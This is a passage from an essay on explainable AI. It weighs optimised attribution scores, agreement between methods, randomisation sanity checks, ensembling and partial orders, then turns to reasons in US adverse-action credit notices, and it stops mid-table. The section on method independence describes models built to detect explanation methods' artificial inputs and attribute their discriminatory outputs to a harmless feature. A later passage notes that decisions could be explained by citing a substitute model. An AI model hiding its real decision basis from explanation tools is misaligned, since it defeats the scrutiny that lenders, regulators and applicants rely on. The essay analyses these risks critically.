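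The reverse approach fixes the accuracy and minimises the length. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) looks for the smallest set of features whose score reaches a threshold δ. The score can be the probability that the model's decision stays the same when those features are held fixed and the others vary. Suppose the three-feature model accepts any case with an output of at least 2, and each feature is independently 0 or 1 with equal probability. For the case (1, 1, 1), holding x3 fixed guarantees acceptance, while holding only x1 or only x2 fixed gives a probability of 0.75. At δ = 0.9, the single smallest set is {x3}. At δ = 0.7, any one of the three features is enough. At δ = 0.6, the empty set is enough, because the model accepts 62.5% of all cases.

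Limits and thresholds are easier to discuss than weights, but someone still has to set them. One proposal in the 2022 review is to avoid this by reporting the whole trade-off curve, from the most faithful explanation to the simplest. This is the most honest presentation, but it doesn't identify a single optimum.

For complex models, the curve may include no explanation that is both simple and accurate. *The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that the complexity an explanation needs can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, even for models whose output changes at a limited rate. Explanations restricted to a small region can be much simpler. Günther and colleagues conjecture that only simple models have useful local explanations for all their predictions. If they are right, the best-scoring attribution for a very complex model may still be of little use, because it is only the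 best in the set chosen for the search.

### Who chooses the criterion

In both studies that combined explanations, the researchers set the weights. Mamalakis and colleagues suggest that users could adjust them for each application, but they arrived at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by comparing different settings and calling the preferred one optimal. This comparison can't determine what the weights should be, because ranking the settings requires a separate standard for a good explanation. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, a philosophical paper from 2021, argues that judging an explanation always involves value judgements that depend on the context, and that simplicity should not be the only virtue. A doctor who will check each highlighted region may accept a long explanation to avoid missing one, while a patient may prefer three reasons that are roughly right.

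Defenders of optimisation can reply, persuasively, that a declared criterion is better than an undeclared one. The work of Han and colleagues implies that a person who picks KernelSHAP has already chosen a neighbourhood and a loss, whether or not they know it. Others can recompute a written score, object to its baseline, or show that the winner changes when the test removes two features instead of one. They cannot challenge reputation, habit or intuition in these ways, and those were the usual reasons given by Krishna and colleagues' participants.

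Declaring a criterion doesn't make it the right one. Shanklin and colleagues distinguish disputes about how to estimate an agreed quantity, which validation can settle, from disputes about which quantity to estimate. A better optimiser helps only with the first kind. Shanklin and colleagues place the conflicts between faithfulness measures mainly in the second. People can agree that a faithful explanation makes correct claims about the model and still disagree about which quantity to estimate.

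Declaring a criterion also does little to prevent bias if its author has already seen the results. With λ = 2.5, a developer who wants to keep x3 out of the explanation can test the removal of single features, and one who wants x3 to be the only reason can test the removal of pairs. Both could truthfully call the result optimal. Publishing the score, the baseline and the weights before computing any explanation would prevent this, though developers would sometimes have to report an explanation that nobody likes.

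## Whether agreement between methods is evidence of correctness

Most of the data scientists Krishna and colleagues interviewed run several explanation methods on the same prediction. If the results match, it is natural to trust them more than a single explanation that maximises a score its author chose. An online catalogue of evaluation measures from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, lists 19 papers that also compare explanations with those of other methods. Some use SHAP or occlusion as the reference, and others take high agreement among methods as a sign that an explanation is reliable.

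Agreement with SHAP is a fair test of a method designed to approximate Shapley values quickly, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are the right explanation. The catalogue also cites Kumar and colleagues' warning that methods may agree because they share a bias.

### The robustness argument

The biologist Richard Levins gave the best-known statement of the idea in 1966, in a paper on simplified models of animal and plant populations: "truth is the intersection of independent lies". Every such model is false in some respect, but a result that many differently simplified models have in common probably doesn't come from any one simplification. The philosopher William Wimsatt later extended the idea to measurements and experiments. Applied to explanations, the robustness argument runs as follows:

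1. Several methods give the same answer to a question about a model, such as which feature mattered most.
2. Each method is more likely to give that answer if it is correct than if it is not.
3. The methods' errors are independent, so a mistake by one does not make the same mistake by another more likely.
4. It would therefore be an unlikely coincidence for all of them to give the same wrong answer.
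5. So the answer is probably correct.

Agreement between methods can be very strong evidence that they are correct. Suppose a model has ten features, one of which matters most. Two methods each independently select that feature with probability 0.6 and otherwise select one of the other nine at random. Both are right with probability 0.6² = 0.36, and both select the same wrong feature with probability 9 × (0.4/9)², or about 0.018. When they agree, they are therefore right about 95% of the time (0.36/0.378).

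If the second method copies the first method half the time, they agree on the right feature with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.48, and on a wrong one with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.018 = 0.209. When they agree, they are right only 70% of the time, not much better than the 60% for one method alone. The table gives two more cases.

| How often each method is right | How their errors are related | How often they agree | How often they are right when they agree |
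|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Independent | 38% | 95% |
| 60% | The second copies the first half the time | 69% | 70% |
| 60% | Every error falls on the same wrong feature | 52% | 69% |
| 20% | Independent | 11% | 36% |

In the third row, neither method copies the other, and an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. Agreement still loses most of its value as evidence, because the methods make the same mistake whenever both are wrong. This could happen with two image methods that both tend to highlight sharp outlines. The last row shows that agreement between two weak methods is weak evidence even if their errors are independent.

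We can't tell from the rate of agreement which case applies. Two independent methods would also agree 69% of the time if each were right 83% of the time, and when they agreed, they would be right over 99% of the time. So with the same rate of agreement, an answer that both methods give could be almost certainly right or have a 30% chance of being wrong.

All these figures depend on the assumption that one feature truly matters most. For the three-feature model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3, the Shapley value ranks x3 first and occlusion ranks x1 and x2 first, and both calculations are exact. Without a further standard for judging the rankings, neither method has a probability of being right.

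The result of a vote among methods depends on which methods are included. Of the six attributions in the first table, four rank x3 first and two rank x1 and x2 first. But three of those four, the Shapley values, integrated gradients and LIME with equal weights, are identical because all three methods divide the product equally. If they count as one method, the vote is tied at two each. Now add two more versions of LIME, which divide a copy's weight by three or by five for each feature switched off. The first gives x1 and x2 a score of 2.25 each and the second gives them 2.5 each, so x1 and x2 win by four to two.

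### Agreement between methods and stability within each

*How can we trust opaque systems?* (Schuster and Boge, 2025) develops the robustness argument into formal criteria for explanations. Explanatory robustness concerns agreement between methods, and explanation method robustness concerns how each method behaves by itself. Each has two conditions.

In the table, X and Y are two methods, and z and w are two cases, each consisting of an input and its output. The distance between explanations is d, and the distance between cases is d′. The function φ converts Y's explanations into a form that can be compared with X's, for example by turning Shapley values into a heatmap. The other Greek letters are tolerances that someone has to set.

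| Criterion | Condition | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Explanatory robustness | Different methods give nearly the same explanation of one case | d(X(z), φ(Y(z))) < ε |
| | Their explanations of very different cases differ | If d′(z, w) > γ, then d(X(z), φ(Y(w))) > ε′ |
| Explanation method robustness | One method explains similar cases similarly | If d′(z, w) < α, then d(X(z), X(w)) < δ |
| | It explains very different cases differently | If d′(z, w) > α′, then d(X(z), X(w)) > δ′ |

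The same conditions apply to explanations of whole models, using the distance between models instead of between cases. Because different cases should sometimes get the same explanation, Schuster and Boge also offer weaker versions of the second and fourth conditions, which need to hold only with high probability.

Agreement on one case is not enough. Two methods that highlight the centre of every photograph agree, and each explains similar cases similarly, but they give the same explanation for a dog and a lorry. Such methods fail the second and fourth conditions. Stability within each method isn't enough either, because two methods can both respond sensibly to changes in the case and still contradict each other. Schuster and Boge therefore recommend checking each method before comparing them. They regard the criteria as necessary for trust but acknowledge that consistency doesn't guarantee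 correctness. Future studies would have to measure how well the criteria predict correct explanations on benchmarks with known answers.

The criteria may be so strict that a correct method can fail them. Schuster and Boge suggest measuring the distance between two models by how much their outputs differ, although they also allow measures that consider architecture. If x1 and x2 always match in the data, f and the earlier g = 3·x1 + 2·x3 have identical outputs, so the distance between them is zero and a stable method should explain them similarly. But their Shapley values differ, as they should, because only f uses x2. Fokkema and colleagues' result creates a similar problem for explanations of single cases, which must sometimes change abruptly between similar people if they always point to a better outcome.

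Requiring the compared methods to have the same goal creates another difficulty. The requirement is sensible, because an explanation of a whole model need not match an explanation of one prediction, but researchers can also use it to explain away any conflict. For example, one could argue that occlusion and the Shapley value have different goals, since occlusion measures the effect of removing a feature and the Shapley value divides a total among the features. If researchers treat every conflict as proof that two methods have different goals, the remaining methods will always agree, and their agreement will be worthless as evidence. To avoid this, researchers would have to state the common goal before they see the results.

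### How independent the methods are

Many popular methods share part of their calculation. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad, gradient times input and integrated gradients all use the gradients of the same network. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) cites a proof that gradient times input can be equivalent to a version of DeepLIFT and a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output back through the network one layer at a time. The proof covers networks with a common type of unit (ReLU), no constant terms and a baseline of zero. For such a network, agreement between the three methods is no more evidence of correctness than the result of one of them.

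LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion need no gradients, but they all replace features with reference values, so an unsuitable baseline can mislead all three. Shared design could also explain why Krishna and colleagues found that gradient methods agreed better within closely related pairs, such as the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, than between pairs. A match between LIME and SmoothGrad would be better evidence of correctness than a match within such a pair, though still not fully independent evidence.

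*Ensembling Post-Hoc Image Explanations*, a 2026 conference paper by Xu, Anguita and colleagues, goes further and claims that explanations of one model are never independent, because they all come from that model. But a common origin is not itself a problem. Two thermometers in one room should agree, because they measure the same temperature. The robustness argument requires only that their errors be independent at any given temperature.

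Xu and colleagues also report that dependence made little practical difference. They trained separate models on non-overlapping parts of a dataset and combined the explanations, and the results were about the same as when all the models had the same training data. This experiment varied the models' training data, so it doesn't show that shared gradients or baselines are harmless when several methods explain one model.

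Someone can also exploit a shared weakness deliberately. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* describes how Slack and colleagues in 2020 built models in which a single feature determined the output, attacked the explanation methods, and measured how often the methods ranked an unused feature first. The discriminatory models in Rawal and colleagues' test of AXE work in this way, switching to a harmless feature on artificial inputs. If a model can detect the artificial inputs of several methods, all of them may attribute its output to the harmless feature, and their agreement will then support a false explanation.

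### Explanations of networks with random weights

Agreement is evidence about a trained network only if the methods would have given different explanations for a different network. Adebayo and colleagues tested whether image explanations change when the network changes. They replaced the learned weights of several networks with random ones, layer by layer from the output back until all the weights were random, and compared the explanations before and after.

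The plain gradient's explanations changed, and so did those of GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to highlight broad regions of an image. The explanations from guided backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the results of GradCAM and guided backpropagation, also changed very little. Agreement between guided backpropagation and Guided GradCAM on a trained network would therefore add very little evidence that their explanations are correct, because Guided GradCAM includes guided backpropagation and neither seems to depend much on what the network has learned.

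In another test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks to memorise the wrong labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit. The researchers also found that its explanations closely resemble the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

When Adebayo and colleagues ignored the signs of the attributions from integrated gradients and gradient times input, the explanations for trained and randomised networks still looked alike and had similar rankings. When they included the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the last layers had random weights. Someone who compares heatmaps by eye could easily mistake the visual similarity for agreement about the model.

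Later studies found problems with the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the result depended on the task. The researchers made images containing several objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation now passed. They highlighted the object that determined the label, and their explanations looked clearly different from those for a random network. But in a photograph of a single bird, a good classifier may well rely on the bird's outline, which an edge detector would also find, so the photograph can't show whether an explanation follows the model or the edges.

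In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found that guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the randomisation test but clearly outperformed the plain gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients on a faithfulness test that covers parts of the image. One of the two reasons they identified for this conflict is that the randomisation test favours noisy explanations. They proved that a common measure of image similarity gives very low values to unrelated random patterns, so an explanation of pure noise appears to respond strongly to the change of weights. Gradients of deep networks are often noisy, which helps them pass the test.

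The other reason is that a partly randomised network keeps much of its original behaviour. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, random later layers can't either, and a faithful explanation should give the lake a low score both before and after randomisation. Some networks also have connections that skip layers, so their outputs remain correlated with the original ones after the researchers randomise a layer, and a faithful explanation should stay partly the same.

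These objections make the randomisation test a poor way to rank methods. The point about the early layers applies less to the original results for guided backpropagation, whose explanations hardly changed even when every layer had random weights. Binder and colleagues also accept that a good method should be sensitive to what the model has learned. Overall, the evidence suggests that guided backpropagation can distinguish between objects but also reproduces much of the image whatever the network does, so its agreement with another method is informative for some images and nearly worthless for others.

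### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Researchers can make methods agree by changing the model, the explanation or the evidence. Laberge and Ahmad's feature groups and the regional explanations described earlier change the explanation by replacing the question with one on which the methods don't conflict.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* changes the model. Its method, PEAR (Post hoc Explainer Agreement Regularization), trains a network to make good predictions and at the same time to have explanations that agree. The training minimises

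(1 − λ) · prediction loss + λ · disagreement loss.

The disagreement loss is low when the plain gradient and integrated gradients give strongly correlated attribution scores. It combines the correlation between the scores with the correlation between their ranks. The weight λ sets how much agreement matters relative to prediction.

Training with λ = 0.5 on a dataset of California house prices raised the pairwise rank agreement between the plain gradient and integrated gradients from 87% to 96% on new cases. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%, although neither was used in training. This is good evidence that the network became easier to explain consistently, rather than only learning to make the two methods used in training agree.

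The price is some accuracy, as the table shows for the researchers' usual mix of the two correlations.

| Dataset | Network, no disagreement loss | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.75 | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank Marketing | 79.1% | 79.0% | 77.9% | 74.4% |
| California Housing | 84.9% | 83.2% | 82.5% | 81.5% |
| Electricity | 81.3% | 80.1% | 79.0% | 73.3% |

The paper counts a loss of accuracy as acceptable if the network still beats a linear model, which people usually regard as explainable without any special method. By this standard, the loss on California Housing is large. The network loses about half its advantage over the linear model at λ = 0.5 and nearly three-quarters at λ = 0.75. When the researchers used only the correlation of the scores, with λ = 0.5, accuracy on this dataset fell to 80.3%, below the linear model's.

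The researchers also checked whether the methods had come to agree on worthless explanations. They doubled the number of features by adding random ones and counted how often an explanation ranked at least one random feature in its top five. A random ranking would do so over 98% of the time. On Bank Marketing and Electricity, training for agreement reduced this rate or left it unchanged for all six methods. The largest drop was for SmoothGrad on Bank Marketing, from 43.1% to 0.1%. But on California Housing, the rate rose for five of the six, including SHAP, where it went from 8.7% to 20.4%.

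The paper concludes that the training does not corrupt the explanations, but the results support this for two of the datasets and leave it in doubt for the third. A random feature in the top five is not always an error in the explanation, because a network can mistakenly learn to use one, and a faithful explanation would then include it. The check also can't show whether the methods divide importance correctly among the useful features.

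Training for agreement made the networks more nearly linear. But when the researchers made networks more linear by penalising large weights instead, agreement hardly improved. This may be because the two methods used in the training can rank features differently even on a linear model. The plain gradient gives only the coefficients, while integrated gradients multiplies each coefficient by the input's distance from the baseline.

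The three-feature model shows what becomes of the original disagreement. The closest additive model to f on inputs of zeros and ones, by average squared error, is

−0.75 + 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 + 2·x3.

Occlusion, the Shapley value and integrated gradients all give (1.5, 1.5, 2) for the simpler model at (1, 1, 1). These values are right for that model, but it outputs 4.25 there instead of f's 5. Resetting x1 lowers its output by 1.5, half as much as it would lower f's. The explanation therefore doesn't help someone who has already received a decision from f. If a lender uses the simpler model for its decisions from the start, the agreement is a real benefit, because the choice of method matters less to the people affected. However, the agreement doesn't show which method was right about f.

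### Choosing a model whose explanation someone expects

In *EXAGREE*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) choose among variants of a model instead of adding a penalty. They start with a trained model and search for variants whose loss is at most 5% higher. A person states which features should matter most, and the search picks the variant whose feature ranking comes closest. People can state these expectations in ordinary words through an interface based on a language model.

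The paper defines plausibility as the rank correlation between the explanation and the ranking a person expects, and faithfulness as the correlation between the explanation and the reference model's true ranking. If the expected ranking and the true one differ, no explanation can score perfectly on both, because it would have to match two different rankings. Changing the model can reduce this conflict, but if every accurate model gives income more importance than age, the search cannot satisfy someone who expects age to come first.

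The experiments covered six datasets. No people took part, so the researchers used the coefficients of a logistic regression to represent a person's expectations. They then measured how closely a neural network's explanation matched those coefficients. They report gains in plausibility of up to 0.43. This figure compares the chosen model with the average of four alternatives, one of which is a random ranking. The fairest comparison uses the same importance measure on the original network.

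| Dataset | Original network | Chosen model | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income) | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.01 |
| Gaussian (synthetic) | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.08 |
| German Credit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| HELOC (home-equity loans) | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.03 |
| GMSC (credit default) | 0.62 | 0.80 | 0.18 |

The reported gains in faithfulness need a similar correction, because Li and colleagues measured faithfulness by comparing the chosen model's explanation with the coefficients of the original logistic regression. A high score therefore shows that the explanation resembles the original model, but not whether it accurately describes the chosen one.

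An explanation that matches expectations is plausible, but the match is not evidence of correctness if the researcher selected the model for that reason. Plausibility can still be a good reason to choose a model. If two models predict equally well, a doctor may reasonably prefer the one that relies on the symptoms she considers relevant. The danger is that a company could make decisions with one model and explain them with another. On data where x1 and x2 always match, someone who wants x2 to seem unimportant could explain the decisions of f by citing g, and no one could detect the substitution from the outputs.

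### Averaging and voting

Averaging changes the explanation without changing the model. In preliminary doctoral work, *Towards Ensemble Explanation Strategies and Solving the Disagreement Problem in XAI* (2025), Pirie weighted each method by how stable its explanation was when the input moved towards similar real cases. He compared this weighted average with the plain average, the median and the single most stable explanation. The weighted and plain averages had the best infidelity scores, and their scores were similar when the methods were about equally stable.

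The infidelity measure favours averages because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, although Decker and colleagues' plain averages never beat the best single method. Averaging doesn't remove errors in the same direction, so if five methods all give an unused feature a score of 2 because of a shared baseline, the average is also 2. Decker and colleagues and Mamalakis and colleagues also built combinations optimised for a measure. These don't depend on agreement in the same way, but they depend on the measure.

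Voting uses only each explanation's ranking of the features. The Borda count, for example, gives a feature points for its place in each ranking and adds them up. Xu and colleagues tested this and three other voting rules on explanations from ten methods, with two kinds of image classifier and four datasets. Each explanation ranked the 20 most important patches of an image.

The theory behind these rules assumes that there is a true ranking π* and that each method's ranking π is a noisy copy of it:

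P(π given π*) ∝ exp(−γ · d(π, π*)).

Here d is the distance between two rankings, and a larger γ means less noise. The probability of a ranking falls exponentially with its distance from the true one. This is the robustness argument in mathematical form, under the assumptions that a true ranking exists and that errors follow this pattern.

Since nobody knows π*, Xu and colleagues combined the top few explanations into one ranking and used that in its place. They then tested statistically whether the distances from this ranking followed the assumed pattern. The table gives faithfulness scores for the ResNet-18 classifier after hiding the top patches, where lower is better.

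| Explanation | ImageNet | Skin images (DermaMNIST) |
|---|---|---|
| Best single method | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| Plain average of all ten | 0.37 | 0.57 |
| Votes of all ten, four rules | 0.35 to 0.39 | 0.51 to 0.55 |
| Votes of the selected methods, four rules | 0.30 to 0.32 | 0.48 to 0.49 |

Combining all the methods was usually worse than using the best single method, while combining a selected group was better. But on a second ImageNet score, based on the classifier's decisions after hiding the same patches, the best single method did better than the selected votes, with 0.34 compared to between 0.37 and 0.43 (lower is again better).

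This is useful evidence that selection matters, but the statistical test can't establish that the methods are close to the truth. It measures their distance from their own combined ranking, and methods that share an error can also cluster around a wrong ranking. The paper does not specify how it orders the explanations before taking the top few, so some of the improvement may come from leaving out weak methods. The independent evidence of quality comes from the faithfulness scores, but using them again raises the problem of choosing a measure.

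### More data and more models

Agreement can also increase because the evidence has improved. *Can we Agree?* (2023) hypothesises that explanations from different accurate models converge as the sample grows. This is plausible if the models differ because a small dataset allows many patterns that later cases would rule out. The robustness argument needs this kind of convergence, in which nobody has adjusted the models or the explanations to match. But if x1 and x2 match in every case, more cases of the same kind will never separate f from g. More data also can't settle a conflict between occlusion and the Shapley value about one fixed model.

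*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) offers evidence that agreement between models can indicate that their explanations are correct. It compared the explanations of equally accurate models on data with known effects. On datasets where the models' SHAP explanations agreed more, the explanations also recovered the true effects better. The paper measured recovery of the effects' direction and strength separately, and the correlation between agreement and recovery was 0.33 on one measure and 0.79 on the other. For LIME, the correlations were 0.22 and 0.70.

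This is probably the best case for the robustness argument in explainable AI. There is a fact of the matter about the effects in the data, and separately trained models can make different errors about them. However, the result concerns what the models reveal about the world, not whether an explanation is faithful to a particular model. An applicant who wants to know why one model refused her could receive an explanation that is true of the population but false of her refusal. The study also used the same explanation method within each comparison, so any error in that method could affect every model's explanation.

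### Reporting only what all acceptable explanations share

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, propose a more cautious use of agreement. Averages and votes produce a complete ranking even where the explanations conflict. Laberge and colleagues instead collect all models of a given type whose error is below a chosen limit and report a statement only if every one of them supports it. For an input x,

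feature i ranks no higher than feature j if |φᵢ(h, x)| ≤ |φⱼ(h, x)| for every acceptable model h.

This comparison includes a feature only if its attribution has the same sign in all the models. The result is a partial order, in which some pairs of features have no ranking. The method uses the same explanation technique throughout, so it addresses differences between models and not explanation disagreement in the strict sense.

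One of their examples shows how averaging attributions can mislead. They generated data from a formula in which x1 and x2 play identical roles, x3 has a smaller effect and x4 has none, then trained five networks on it. At an input where x1 and x2 were equal, x2 had the larger attribution in four networks and x1 in the fifth, which was the second most accurate. The average attributions were 4.65 for x2 and 3.90 for x1, even though the two features contribute equally in the formula. The partial order leaves x1 and x2 unranked and places both above x3. It omits x4 because the sign of its attribution differed between networks.

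Laberge and colleagues used additive models to predict house prices. For these models, SHAP and averaged integrated gradients give the same attributions. They accepted every model whose error was at most $200 above the minimum. In all of these models, the quality of materials was the most important reason for the high predicted price of one expensive house. Three other features also mattered in every model, but their order varied. For the cheapest house, the lack of a garage lowered the predicted price in the best-fitting model, but the partial order omitted this feature because some acceptable models gave it the opposite sign.

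The same approach can be applied to several methods that explain one model. It rests on a different inference from the robustness argument. If a set of explanations contains a correct one, then whatever all of them imply is correct. The methods need not be independent, so adding a near-copy of one does no harm. But the set must contain a correct explanation, and Slack and colleagues' manipulated models show how every method in a set can be wrong.

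The table applies this idea to f at (1, 1, 1), adding one attribution at a time.

| Attribution added to the set | What all attributions in the set share |
|---|---|
| Shapley value (1.5, 1.5, 2) | The whole attribution |
| Occlusion (3, 3, 2) | x1 and x2 are equal and positive; x3 gets 2 |
| Adding a feature alone (0, 0, 2) | x1 and x2 are equal and not negative; x3 gets 2 |
| Best infidelity when the test removes pairs (1.5, 1.5, 3.5) | x1 and x2 are equal and not negative; x3 gets at least 2 |
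| Adding features in a fixed order (0, 3, 2) | No feature is negative; x3 gets at least 2 |

After the second row, the shared statements describe the model quite well without dividing the joint effect of x1 and x2. By the last row, little of interest remains. How much the report contains therefore depends on which explanations are considered acceptable, and a rule for agreement can't determine that. For instance, one could exclude the fixed order because it treats identical features differently, but that appeals to an axiom. Laberge and colleagues face the same choice with models, since a higher limit on error admits more models and leaves fewer statements. They suggest plotting this trade-off and choosing a limit that could be raised slightly without losing many statements.

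Anyone who controls the set of explanations can hide an unwelcome reason by adding one explanation that gives that feature the opposite sign, which removes it from the report. Laberge and colleagues' analysis of COMPAS risk scores shows that a small change to the set can be enough. They compared a 22-year-old Black man who had no prior offences and a risk score of 6 with a 54-year-old white man who had three prior offences and a risk score of 3. They had no access to the COMPAS model, which uses 137 features, so they fitted their own models to its scores using seven. In the best-fitting model, race contributed to the younger man's higher predicted score. When they also accepted models with a training loss up to 2% higher, race had the opposite sign in some of them, so the partial order no longer included it. Age remained the most important reason in every accepted model.

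## Choosing an explanation for a purpose, with refused loans as the case

Axioms, scores and agreement all leave someone with a choice to make, whether of a baseline, a weight or the methods to compare. Starting from the use of the explanation can make that choice less arbitrary. A purpose specifies who is asking, what they will do with the answer, and what the answer must not hide. For a purpose P, let E_P be the set of explanations that hide none of these things, and let U_P(e) measure how well the recipient can do what they intend after receiving e. An explanation e* in E_P is optimal for P if

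U_P(e*) ≥ U_P(e) for every e in E_P.

This has the same form as the earlier definition of a best score, but here we can test the score independently by checking whether recipients manage to do what they intended.

Suppose the three-feature model f = 3·x1·x2 + 2·x3 measures credit risk, and a lender refuses anyone whose output is above 2.5. An applicant at (1, 1, 1) has an output of 5 and wants to know which single feature to return to 0 to get the loan. Changing x1 or x2 lowers the output to 2, which is enough, but changing x3 lowers it only to 3. The Shapley value is a poor guide for her because it ranks x3 first, while x1 and x2 tie as the best answer. If the limit is 1, she has to change x3 and either x1 or x2, so two answers tie again. In both cases, her purpose rules out most explanations but leaves more than one.

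### What lenders must tell refused applicants

In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse action notice. This duty comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and from Regulation B, which implements it. The notice must give the principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency that issues the regulation, also publishes an official interpretation, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, which adds detail:

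- The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored.
- The notice may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear to the applicant.
- There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help.
- The notice need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. "Length of residence" is enough.
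- If a single factor, such as a bankruptcy, triggers an automatic refusal, the notice must name it.

The regulation also bars lenders from giving some vague reasons, such as simply citing their internal standards or the applicant's failure to reach the qualifying score, according to America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*

The lender does not have to use any particular method to select the reasons. The interpretation gives two examples. The lender can compare the applicant's score on each factor with the average among applicants who only just passed, or with the average among all applicants. It then names the factors on which she fell furthest below that average.

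These two methods can disagree. Suppose a lender adds 2 penalty points for each missed payment and 1 for each recent credit inquiry (a request by a lender to see someone's credit history). An applicant has two missed payments and five inquiries. Applicants who barely passed have, on average, no missed payments and three inquiries, so compared with them she is 4 points worse on missed payments and 2 points worse on inquiries. If the average across all applicants is one of each, she is 2 points worse on missed payments and 4 points worse on inquiries. The main reason for refusal is therefore missed payments under the first method and inquiries under the second, and both answers comply with the rule. Both methods also assume that each factor has its own score, so they don't show how to handle interactions between factors.

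Recent changes have left the duty to give reasons in place. According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew two circulars about these notices on May 12, 2025. One of them had stated that the duty applies in full to lenders who use complex algorithms. On April 22, 2026, the agency issued a final rule that changed other parts of Regulation B. According to the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a practice that looks neutral could count as discrimination because of its unequal results. The same page still lists notification of adverse action among the regulation's subjects, and Shanklin and colleagues report that the rule kept the notice requirements and the ban on treating people differently because of a protected characteristic.

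GAO's report to Congress, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), gives the rule's effective date as July 21, 2026. At least two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *NFHA et al v. CFPB et al* (2026) is the complaint in one. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes a second, which two organisations brought in Massachusetts on October 29.

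The CFPB set out two purposes for the notices in the other withdrawn circular. They help prevent and identify discrimination, because lenders have to explain their decisions. They also help applicants improve their credit or correct a lender's mistakes.

### Ranking reasons against an approved applicant

Nair, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, proposed a procedure for selecting reasons when a model predicts the risk of default. The researchers worked at the bank Wells Fargo, which later applied for a patent on the procedure. It has four steps:

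1. Choose a reference profile that the lender would approve.
2. Combine closely correlated features into groups, such as several measures of late payment.
3. Take the difference between the applicant's and the reference's log-odds of default, and divide it among the groups with the baseline Shapley value.
4. Name the groups with the largest contributions.

The reference is the baseline. Nair and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME don't suit this task, because a linear model that fits well near the applicant may fit badly at a distant reference.

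They tried the procedure on simulated data about 50,000 credit-card customers, using a neural network as the model. The lender refuses anyone whose predicted probability of default is above 25%. The reference, which takes the 75th percentile of each feature, has a predicted probability of 1.6%. The table shows how the procedure divides the difference between this probability and that of each of two refused applicants.

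| Group of features | Applicant with 29.4% risk | Applicant with 85.8% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Credit age (time since first credit product) | 1.925 (59.4%) | 1.785 (30.2%) |
| Credit inquiries | 1.173 (36.2%) | 0 |
| Late payments | 0 | 4.476 (75.7%) |
| Balances | 0.126 (3.9%) | −0.328 (−5.5%) |
| Utilization (use of available credit) | 0.018 (0.5%) | −0.018 (−0.3%) |

A notice for the first applicant would list credit age and inquiries, and one for the second would list late payments and credit age. Without grouping, the second applicant's two largest contributions would both have come from late payments, so a notice with two reasons would have listed the same problem twice and left out credit age. Grouping also raised the contribution of credit age from 1.565 to 1.785, although credit age was not in any group.

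However, a group of features can be too broad for a notice. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) points out that a positive contribution from revolving credit doesn't show whether the notice should name high utilization, a high balance or a low credit limit. Even if the contributions add up exactly to the difference from the reference, that doesn't show that the reference was appropriate.

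### Which choices the setting justifies

Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the setting of a refused loan justifies this ranking. They first expressed the ranking in their faithfulness functional. For notices of a fixed length, the procedure gives the same order as ranking them by a correlation. This correlation is between the fall in log-odds when a random set of factors takes the reference's values and the share of the notice's factors that are in that set. With four factors, each set of one or three counts twice as much as each set of two. They then asked what could justify the choice of reference and the treatment of interactions, and left the other parts of the measure for future work.

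They conclude that the setting supports a reference tied to the standard for approval. A notice explains why the lender refused the application rather than approving it, and one of the two official example methods uses applicants who just passed as the reference. The educational purpose also favours a reference close to the standard, because an applicant needs to know where she fell short. The rules provide weaker support than these other reasons, since the second official method uses all applicants, including those the lender refuses.

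The first applicant in the table shows how much the reference matters. On the log-odds scale, she is at −0.88, the approval limit is at −1.10 and the reference is at −4.12. She needed to lower her log-odds by only 0.22 to be approved, but the procedure divides the whole difference between her and the reference, and about 93% of that lies beyond the limit. Her three inquiries in the past year contributed 1.01, and the effect of inquiries was roughly linear, so one fewer would probably have been enough. Yet the explanation ranks credit age first, which she can't change quickly.

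Nair and colleagues allow for a reference at the nearest point on the approval limit, but they warn that the limit is itself an estimate and that a different reference for each person may be hard to explain to customers.

The setting doesn't determine how to treat interactions. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and high utilization raise her log-odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Delinquency (late payment) adds 3 and inquiries add 2.5, each independently, for a total of 9.5 above the reference. The last column of the table adds the assumption that the lender refuses anyone more than 6 above the reference.

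| Factor | Baseline Shapley value | Fall if she corrects only this factor | Decision after that correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | Approved |
| High utilization | 2 | 4 | Approved |
| Delinquency | 3 | 3 | Refused |
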